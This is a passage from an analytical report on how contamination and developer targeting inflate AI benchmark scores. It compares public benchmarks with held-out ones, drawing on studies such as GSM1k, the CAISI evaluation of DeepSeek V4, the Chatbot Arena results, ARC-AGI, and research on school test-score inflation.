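ERNIE fell from first place to last, and its scores dropped in code, general knowledge, mathematics and science. If contamination raised its scores in all these fields, the gains would look much like broad improvement.

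The recalculation is harsh because it assumes the model could not have solved any recited question without having seen it. The published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the recited GSM8K questions right, but also about 86% of the others. Either it had memorized many questions it did not recite, or it could have solved most of the test anyway. The recitations prove that the model had seen those questions, but not how much of its score depended on having seen them.

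Contamination can even make useless training look effective. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers. Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved at math even when the rewards were random or incorrect. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The same rewards did little for Meta's Llama 3.1 or made it worse.

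Wu and colleagues then gave the models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The Qwen model completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Neither model completed any questions from LiveMathBench, a newer test. They also created a set of random arithmetic problems, which the Qwen model could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse.

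The gains on MATH-500 came partly from memorized answers, but also from the Qwen model getting used to the standard chat format. The model initially did much worse when its prompt used that format. In any experiment that starts from a base model, this kind of adjustment can look like learning.

### When training in one field helps in others

Some training does improve skills that nobody targeted. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers. The other was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. The table shows some of the gains in logits.

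| | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.31 | 0.54 | −0.41 | −1.22 | −1.12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.55 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score on all 12 tests in the study, while fine-tuning lowered it on seven. Judged by mathematics and science scores alone, the two models would have seemed about equally good. The fine-tuned model in the table learned from solutions that included the larger model's full reasoning. Another version, trained on shorter solutions, lost much less on MC-TACO but also gained less in mathematics.

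Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and choice of words less than fine-tuning did. That may be why reinforcement learning preserved other skills. They saw the same difference between the two methods among more than 20 public models, although those models also differed in their data and developers.

The amount of transfer is harder to measure. Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reasoning tests outside mathematics, the result for the reinforcement learning model is about 80%, but it would be about 15% without ACPBench, a planning test. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, and both trained models scored over 65%. A jump that large probably means the base model often failed to give its answers in the expected form.

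Other experiments also favor reinforcement learning. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Their accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83% to 88% with reinforcement learning, but did not improve with fine-tuning alone. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained each model in one of four fields and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy in each of the others. This minimum was higher than the base model's in nine of the twelve combinations. Training in mathematics helped in every other field, while training in SQL, a language for querying databases, gave the worst result in mathematics.

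The training method alone does not determine whether gains transfer. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on about 10,300 records of software engineering work, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 47% to 50%. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) found transfer in the opposite direction, from command-line tasks to SWE-bench. Gains from reinforcement learning can also fail to transfer. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes a controlled case in which a model trained this way learned strategies that were correct on problems like those in training but failed on different ones.

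Transfer also depends on which tasks a model trains on. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) tested which kinds of practice help a model fix bugs in large projects. Writing short, self-contained programs helped less than writing documentation for a large project, even though writing short programs seems closer to bug fixing. More complex tasks and longer records of work transferred better. In *Gym-V* (2026), which trained models on visual puzzles and games, training on a broad set of tasks transferred to new categories, while training on a narrow set tended to hurt performance.

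### A larger model trained on coding tasks

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. An exception is Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, who used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. Its scores rose on all six of the outside coding tests they ran:

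| Test | Before | After | Released after the training data was collected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | No |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Yes |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | Yes |

The tasks in SWE-Marathon require building complete software systems, which takes hours, and the training included no tasks that long. The model was tested on only 20 tasks. It solved one before training and five afterward.

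Mehta and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training to see what it had learned. The original model often came close. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. In one task it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and so failed 16 of 137 checks. The trained model was better at following every requirement, testing its work and preserving what already worked, which are useful habits in many kinds of project. Because an attempt has to pass every check to count, a model that becomes modestly more careful can score much higher.

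These results call for caution because the researchers work at Surge AI, whose task collections they used for training. They also ran each test once and took two of the original model's scores from public leaderboards. All six tests involve coding agents, so the researchers would have missed losses in other fields. However, the same group has reported more distant transfer. A model trained on office work, with no software engineering tasks, improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro.

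It is unclear why the gains of Mehta and colleagues' model spread to other tests when those of Shibaev and colleagues' seven models mostly did not. Mehta and colleagues' model was at least 30 times as large, and its tests were more like its training. The training method may also have helped. DeepSWE-Preview, the only one of the seven to improve on three of the four other tests, was trained with reinforcement learning alone. But its largest improvement on those tests was 4.5 points, barely more than the standard error, and it had a different base model from the rest.

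### Which patterns separate narrow from broad improvement

The experiments suggest that some patterns are much better evidence than others:

| Pattern of gains | After narrow training | After training that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain on one test, none on closely related tests | SWE-agent-LM-32B; MuSR near-duplicates | Not in these experiments |
| Gains in one field, large losses in others | Fine-tuning on mathematics | Not in these experiments |
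| Gains throughout a family of related tests | Data aimed at WinoGrande; MBPP near-duplicates | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks |
| Gains on nearly every test in a familiar suite | Data aimed at ten standard tests | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
| Gain disappears when the questions change but the method of solution does not | Copies of MATH; imitations of GSM8K | Not in these experiments |

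Flat scores on closely related tests are the clearest sign of narrow training in ordinary results. Large losses elsewhere are also a warning, but they may only mean that the developer improved a useful skill and carelessly damaged another. Rewording the questions gives the most direct evidence of memorization, but it requires running a new test.

Gains that spread to other benchmarks are harder to interpret because they may come from a shared skill, from training data that resembles one of the tests, or from contamination of several tests.

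The benchmark with the largest gain is not necessarily the target either. In *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), AI systems tried to improve themselves by changing their own model or agent software. One system, whose goal was to become a better agent, gained 2.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test closest to that goal, but 16.7 points on the mathematics contest AIME 2026. The contest has only 30 problems, so chance may account for much of the difference. In addition, the system changed only its agent software, which affects every task that uses it.

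Narrow training is probably harder to detect in leading models than in these experiments. Six of Shibaev and colleagues' seven models gained about 2 logits or more on SWE-bench, well above the 1.4 logits at which Q has a good chance of detecting a target in the five-test example. But those models started at 7% or less, and a leading model that already scores 60% would have to reach 92% to gain 2 logits. Its developer can also train it for many other tests, which would prevent the flat scores and losses that revealed narrow training in the smaller models.

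Later training can also remove the evidence. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports scores before and after a short stage of training on coding agents. SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6% to 67.8% and LiveCodeBench from 73.4% to 75.6%, while scores for mathematics and following instructions fell by less than half a point. After two more stages of training, the released model was back at 65.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so comparing it only with the model from before the coding stage would show no gain on that benchmark.

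## Comparing targeted benchmarks with held-out ones

Several explanations can fit the gains on public benchmarks equally well. An evaluator can tell them apart by comparing those gains with gains on held-out benchmarks, whose questions the developer could not see or train on. Education researchers have used the same method since about 1991 to check whether rising exam scores mean that students have learned more.

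### Score inflation in schools

Suppose a magazine tests job applicants' vocabulary with 40 words, and someone teaches each applicant those words on the way to the test. Nearly everyone scores high, but their vocabularies have hardly grown. Koretz (2008) uses this example in *Measuring Up* to explain score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in proficiency in the subject. The 40 words were a fair sample until the applicants studied them.

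In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and penalize schools based on their results on a new state test. Education Week (1994) reported that the average score across five subjects rose in a single year from 26.4 to 33.2 points in fourth grade and from 27.9 to 38.4 in twelfth grade. The state legislature had required the test to follow the frameworks of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no rewards or penalties. NAEP could therefore serve as an audit test, a second test of similar material that teachers have little reason to prepare students for.

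*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) reports that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test in the first two years, but did not rise on NAEP. After three years, mathematics scores in fourth and eighth grade had risen about four times as much on the state test as on NAEP. Kentucky's teachers seem to have known why. They attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996).

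Inflation does not account for all of the gain that fails to appear on the audit test. In *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, Koretz and Hamilton (2003) point out that even meaningful gains carry over only partly, because no two tests measure quite the same thing. They conclude that simply comparing the two gains is useful only when the difference is very large, as it was in Kentucky.

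Correlations between the two tests would not have revealed the score inflation in Kentucky. They stayed stable even though the inflation was severe, because students who did well on one test still tended to do well on the other. Correlations between benchmarks also stay stable when developers' targeting changes a benchmark's intercept but not its loading.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton et al., 2000) found a smaller but still large difference. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the Texas state test, depending on students' race or ethnicity, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Nationwide, NAEP reading scores rose by nearly as much as they did in Texas. Klein and colleagues did not know what caused the difference between the two tests, but considered narrow test preparation plausible. Texas published its test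 questions every year, and the next year's questions were very similar.

They also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Scores on the state mathematics test correlated at 0.81 with scores on the state reading test, but at only 0.46 with scores on another mathematics test. The schools were not a representative sample, and the other mathematics test asked for written answers instead of multiple choice. Even so, the result suggests that tests people prepare for together, including those in a benchmark suite, may correlate more closely than tests of the same subject.

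### How preparation inflates a score

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, proposed a way to separate meaningful gains from inflated ones. They treat a test as a collection of "performance elements", which include topics, question formats and details of the scoring. An element's test weight is how strongly it affects the score. Its inference weight is how much it matters for the conclusion that people want to draw. If Δᵢ is the improvement on element i, wᵢ its test weight and vᵢ its inference weight, we can write the idea as:

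inflation = Σ wᵢΔᵢ − Σ vᵢΔᵢ

Suppose a subject has four equally important topics, and a test weights the first two at 60% and 40% and leaves out the others. Teachers spend more time on the tested topics, where students improve by 10 points, and less on the other two, where students get 4 points worse. The test score rises by 10 points, but knowledge of the whole subject rises by only 3, so the score gain is inflated by 7 points.

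Koretz and colleagues call this reallocation. The students are better at the tested topics, but those topics no longer represent the subject. Coaching, by contrast, teaches students to exploit incidental features of a test, so their scores can overstate even the tested skill. One test-preparation book advised students to memorize common sets of side lengths for right triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. Students who do this can answer some questions about the Pythagorean theorem without understanding it.

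AI developers can raise a benchmark score through reallocation or coaching. Training a model on bug fixing at the expense of other programming is reallocation, while training it on the answer format of one benchmark is coaching. A held-out test has to cover skills that the public test leaves out to detect reallocation, and the same skills in a different form to detect coaching.

Keeping test questions secret is therefore not enough by itself. Koretz describes a New York mathematics standard on percentages for which the state wrote 12 questions over five years. Eleven took one of two forms, so students could learn a routine for each form and answer questions they had never seen. Olmo 3's gain on the half of MuSR it had not trained on was a similar case.

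### Calculating the contrast

Subtracting Kentucky's gain on NAEP from its gain on the state test removes anything that affects both tests equally, including real learning. It also removes constant differences between them, for instance if students always try less hard on NAEP. But one test may still respond more to the same amount of learning. An evaluator of AI models can allow for this by subtracting the same difference for a reference model:

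contrast = (T₁ − H₁) − (T₀ − H₀)

T₁ is the new model's gain on tests that its developer may have targeted, and H₁ is its gain on held-out tests of similar content and difficulty. T₀ and H₀ are the reference model's gains on the same tests. Suppose a new model gains 1.2 logits on public coding tests and 0.5 on held-out ones, while a rival released at about the same time gains 0.8 and 0.6 over its own predecessor. The new model's gain is 0.7 logits larger on the public tests than on the held-out ones, and the rival's is 0.2 larger, so the contrast is 0.5 logits in the direction that targeting would produce.

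A contrast is less precise than any of the four gains in it because it combines their errors. If each gain has a standard error of 0.2 logits and an ordinary spread of 0.3, the contrast has a standard error of 0.72, so a result of 0.5 is weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging over five public and five held-out tests reduces the standard error to 0.32 if the tests' errors are independent. Even then, the contrast must reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

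The reference model should have improved by about as much as the new one, because otherwise a difference in slope between the benchmarks can look like targeting. Suppose the public tests have a slope of 1.5 and the held-out tests a slope of 1. A new model whose capability rises by 1 gains 1.5 logits on the public tests and 1.0 on the held-out tests, a difference of 0.5. A reference model whose capability rises by 0.4 gains 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of 0.2. The new model's difference is 0.3 larger, although neither developer targeted any benchmark. Dividing each gain by its benchmark's slope would correct this, but evaluators have run most private tests on only a few models, so they can rarely estimate those slopes well.

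If both developers targeted the public tests equally, the contrast is zero. Koretz acknowledges a similar limit on his proposal to embed unfamiliar audit questions in a regular exam. When designers add those questions after preparation has begun, comparing schools can reveal only differences in inflation, not the total amount.

Many evaluators run only current models and have no gains to compare. They can instead enter the new model's scores in the formula as T₁ and H₁ and the reference model's as T₀ and H₀. This version is weaker because the result also reflects any strengths and weaknesses the two models already had.

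### Benchmarks that developers report

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* runs this kind of test on many models at once. Anson Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the benchmarks that no developer had reported tended to be newer and harder. This left 9 reported benchmarks, which they compared with the 10 unreported ones that had the most model scores.

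The researchers estimated every model's capability from each set separately. They added the same benchmark to both sets to put the estimates on one scale, and repeated the analysis with different choices of shared benchmark. On average, models came out 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. The paper describes this as a sixth of a year of progress, but at its own estimate of 0.55 units a year for leading models, it is more than a fifth of a year, or about 2.6 months.

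The researchers then split the benchmarks into two sets at random, 100 times for each choice of common benchmark, to see how often chance produced a difference as large as the one they had observed. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. The researchers concluded that the results were not statistically significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report them selectively.

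A test with so few benchmarks could easily miss a real effect. If differences due to chance follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.22 for a difference of 0.12 units implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted differences in both directions. The inflation would then have to equal about six to eight months of progress for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

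Publishing a score is also a weak sign of targeting. One developer's report is enough to label a benchmark as optimized-for, even though the other seven may have ignored it. The reported group includes FrontierMath, even though most of its problems are private. The Agent Company, a test of office work, counts as unreported, but developers who train models in simulated offices may raise their models' scores on it without mentioning it.

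Such mislabeling shrinks the measured difference. Suppose targeting a benchmark adds 0.3 units, and developers targeted two-thirds of the reported benchmarks and one-third of the unreported ones. The expected difference between the groups is then only 0.1 units, close to what the researchers found.

The choice of models may have further reduced the measured difference between targeted and held-out benchmarks. Ho and colleagues avoided models heavily optimized for one benchmark, such as the many specialized agents for SWE-bench Verified. That was sensible for estimating general capability, but it removed some of the clearest cases of targeting from the data. The test also averages over all models, so strong targeting by a few developers would have little effect on the result.

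### DeepSeek V4 on public and held-out tests

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published an evaluation of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

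CAISI describes two of its nine benchmarks as held out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, its own unpublished test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. The other is the semi-private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen. The table shows DeepSeek V4's scores beside those of two American models. A positive lead means DeepSeek V4 did better.

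| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Lead over Opus (logits) | Lead over mini (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 41% | −0.65 | 0.12 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | – | −0.69 | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 32% | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 73% | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
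| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 87% | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 90% | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 92% | 0.43 | 0.74 |

DeepSeek V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 in science and ahead in mathematics, but 0.65 to 0.69 logits behind on the held-out tests. We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had tuned the model for well-known public tests. CAISI ruled out some simpler explanations by committing to its benchmarks in advance, running the model on hardware it rented with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond.

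The size of the contrast depends heavily on three nearly saturated mathematics tests. DeepSeek V4's average lead over Opus 4.6 is 0.12 logits on the seven tests that are not held out and −0.67 on the two that are, a contrast of 0.78. If each model's score on each test has a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, as Epoch AI's figures suggested, the standard error of the contrast is 0.45. Without the mathematics tests, the contrast falls to 0.45 and its standard error is 0.49. If DeepSeek V4's score on OTIS-AIME-2025 dropped from 97% to 95%, its lead on that test would halve.

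SWE-bench Verified and PortBench are the closest pair in content, since both involve software engineering. DeepSeek V4 trailed by 0.28 logits on the first and 0.65 on the second, a difference of 0.37. Assuming the same ordinary spread, this comparison of two models on two tests has a standard error of 0.8.

The held-out tests may also separate models more sharply. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.6 by 0.12 logits on SWE-bench Verified, but by 0.86 on PortBench and 0.79 on ARC-AGI-2. The contrast between SWE-bench Verified and PortBench is therefore 0.74 logits. If DeepSeek's contrast of 0.37 proved that it had targeted SWE-bench Verified, this larger one would be even stronger proof that Anthropic had done so. A more natural explanation is that PortBench has a steeper slope, so any difference in general capability looks larger there.

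Changing the reference model to GPT-5.4 mini supports this explanation. CAISI's overall estimate, which uses item response theory, puts DeepSeek V4 at 800 points, much closer to GPT-5.4 mini at 749 than to Opus 4.6 at 999. DeepSeek V4 led GPT-5.4 mini by 0.05 logits on SWE-bench Verified and 0.12 on PortBench. The contrast is −0.07, so there is no sign that DeepSeek V4's public score was more inflated than GPT-5.4 mini's. OpenAI may have tuned its small model for public tests to the same degree, in which case the inflation would cancel out. But the same pattern would also appear if DeepSeek V4 had modest general capability and neither company had targeted the tests.

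DeepSeek V4 may simply be weaker at agent tasks. Its deficit on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, was nearly as large as on the held-out tests. CAISI developed that benchmark from challenges on a university's platform and does not describe it as held out. But CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's score on it from only some of the tasks, and weakness at agent tasks would not explain the deficit on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles.

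*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a later joint study by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar weakness in another Chinese model. Kimi K3 attempted 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. It never reached the most serious outcome, control over what code the target runs, whereas the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. A model can therefore trail badly on a public test if the work is long and difficult enough.

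Keeping a test private makes it harder for developers to prepare for it, but it also means that outsiders cannot check the results and fewer people can find mistakes in the test. CAISI has promised a full description of PortBench, but for now nobody else can examine its tasks for faults or for features that happen to suit one company's models. Faults can be widespread, as in FrontierMath, which had errors in many of its problems before its 2026 update.

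### How far open models trail

A 2026 analysis compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best open models were about 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on the eight private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

The analysts measured the lag with score thresholds, usually 5 points apart. For each threshold, they recorded when the first closed model crossed it and when the first open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed some of them in January 2025, about 4.3 months later. The analysts collected about 110 of these lags and drew a smooth trend through each group.

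Unlike comparing logits, this method does not depend on equal intervals, because stretching or compressing a benchmark's scale would not change the date when a model passes a given level of performance. It does require that someone tested the right models promptly. If nobody ran the first open model capable of crossing a threshold, the lag will look too long. The analysts used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which thresholds had this problem, then reviewed its decisions and overruled some.

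This comparison measures open models against closed ones and finds a difference of about 4 months. The analysts suspect that developers of open models filter benchmark questions out of their training data less thoroughly, or train more for the tests. They also speculate that open models trail even further on real work, because large developers of closed models have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

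Errors in how the models were hosted could have produced part of the difference. Evaluators who want to keep a test private often avoid sending its questions to a Chinese developer's own servers. They instead use companies that promise not to store the questions, and some of those companies run the model slightly incorrectly. This would lower open models' scores mainly on private tests. CAISI avoided the problem by downloading DeepSeek V4's weights and running the model itself.

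The private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath questions, and evaluators have sent ARC-AGI questions to closed developers' servers to test their models. If closed developers benefited from this, their models crossed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the private tests exaggerate the lag.

The content of the tests is another possible cause. All three benchmarks that the analysts classified as reasoning tests were private, and that category had the longest lag. Open models might be weak at that kind of reasoning, or they might look weak because the tests were private, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The scores also vary in quality. Developers supplied many of the scores for older public tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, while one organization ran all the models on each of several private tests.

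The ideal comparison would use pairs of tests that differ only in whether developers could see them. GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, comes close to this for grade-school mathematics, but most of the 17 benchmarks have no such counterpart.

### Reconciling the results

The longer lag on private tests is consistent with *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which found no significant difference when it pooled open and closed models, using data that ended in 2025. The later analysis compared open models with closed ones on private tests, so it could not detect inflation of public scores that was equal across all developers, though the pooled comparison could. The later analysis would be more likely to detect inflation by the developers of open models alone.

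The two comparisons also group benchmarks differently. The first counts FrontierMath as optimized-for because developers had reported scores on it, while the second counts it as private. If developers could not train on its private problems, including it in the reported group would make that group's scores look less inflated than the public group's.

The first test was also too weak to rule out an effect as large as the one the second test found, which was four months of progress, or about 0.18 capability units. If targeting had raised every model's results on the reported benchmarks by that much, the first test would have had only a one-in-three to one-in-two chance of a significant result. If targeting had affected only half of the models, the chance would have been about 15%.

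## Releases whose gains did not carry over

When a gain does not carry over to another test, the right conclusion depends on the test. A lower score on a fresh copy of the benchmark, with new questions of the same type and difficulty, is direct evidence that the original score was inflated. A low score on a harder test of the same kind is much weaker evidence, because even a real improvement hardly raises a score near the bottom of the logistic curve.

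A model can also disappoint in real use because customers care about things the benchmark does not measure, such as whether code is easy to maintain. In that case, even an accurate score may be a poor guide to how useful the model is.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

By 2024, many researchers suspected that some of the high scores on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, came from contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k to test this. GSM1k is a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, written by people without help from language models.

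GSM1k was designed to match GSM8K in the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

The table shows some of the results in percent, with drops in percentage points. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems. The other prompt used worked examples from outside GSM8K and a different answer format.

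| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

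Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. The leading models' scores hardly changed, which largely dispelled the suspicion that they were inflated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models may have learned to solve such problems even if they had seen GSM8K in training. Mistral Large may be an example. It was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation, and it seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone.

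Later releases also scored high on GSM1k. In mid-2024, developers of the top models reported scores above 95% on GSM8K. Scale AI, the data company where the researchers worked, published a GSM1k leaderboard called *Math*, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.6%. People checked the answers by hand, which made a large difference for some models. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% on the leaderboard but 82.4% in the paper, where an automatic grader marked correct answers wrong if they were in an unexpected format. This 12.8-point difference is larger than any drop in the table.

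The size of a single model's drop is also uncertain because it depends on the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank by more than half with a different prompt, and Phi-3 Medium's disappeared. A drop across a family of models is more convincing.

Memorization was probably only part of the cause. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a fairly low probability of generating the text. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a reward model that judged each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues think this may have leaked the reasoning even if the questions themselves never leaked. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

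These drops were too small to predict reliably from the pattern of gains. Measured in logits, the largest was Math-Shepherd's, at 0.44, which is about the ordinary spread of a model's scores around its general level. In the earlier five-test example, targeting had to add about 1.4 logits before Q was likely to detect it.

Phi-2 scored 56.6% on GSM8K, slightly above Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times as large. On GSM1k, Phi-2 scored 50.4% and Llama 2 70B scored 54.4%. Dismissing Phi-2's GSM8K score as too good for a model of its size would have been only partly right, because the score was inflated but Phi-2 still came close to the much larger model on problems it could not have seen.

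A fresh copy also cannot show how far a skill extends, because it contains the same kind of problems as the original.

### A ranking for a different version of the model

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and publicized its high place on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between anonymous answers. The version on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat" variant, and the released version placed far lower. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models, says that reports that the two versions differed led to criticism and new leaderboard rules. The high ranking may have been accurate for the variant, but the public could not use that model.

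Meta had also tried many variants before the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports finding 27 private Meta models on the Arena in March 2025. The Arena let some companies test models privately and publish only the scores they chose.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model, which received 1,052 and 1,069 points, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them.

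Training on the Arena's data can help too. The questions keep changing, but 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues trained a small model with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions. GPT-4o judged how often its answers beat those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
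|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 1.18 logits, while the score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell by 0.03. A large gain in a chat ranking with no gain elsewhere is therefore a reason to suspect tuning for the ranking, but not strong evidence of it. A model can become more pleasant to talk to without knowing more, and some customers would value that. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how the Arena treated its models.

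The label on Llama 4's leaderboard entry was a better warning than any pattern in the scores. Anyone who recorded the exact version behind each score would have noticed that the Arena result came from a different version than the one released.

### Harder tests in the ARC-AGI series

Chollet created ARC-AGI-1 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that an early version of its reasoning model o3 had solved most of the test's puzzles, far more than earlier language models had. ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, and o3 solved only a few percent of them.

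Little in o3's gains at release suggested that it would score low on ARC-AGI-2. Besides its gain on ARC-AGI-1, the model had improved a great deal in science and mathematics, as we would expect if its abilities had grown broadly. The low score did not show that the ARC-AGI-1 gain was false, because the new puzzles could have been too hard even for a model that had really improved.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) is the technical report on that year's contest to solve the ARC-AGI puzzles. It concluded that leading models' reasoning was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reasoned well only in areas their training had covered. It also warned of new forms of contamination. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had all begun to report ARC-AGI scores in 2025, which gave them a reason to prepare for the tests.

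Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were low at first, but in CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.5 about 79%. Recent models did far worse on ARC-AGI-3, which was released in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

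Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose even faster, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, but the two scores came from different agent software. The technology news site TNW explains this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, after earlier publishing the comparison without mentioning the difference.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both the standard software and OpenAI's adapter. The standard software carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

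| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
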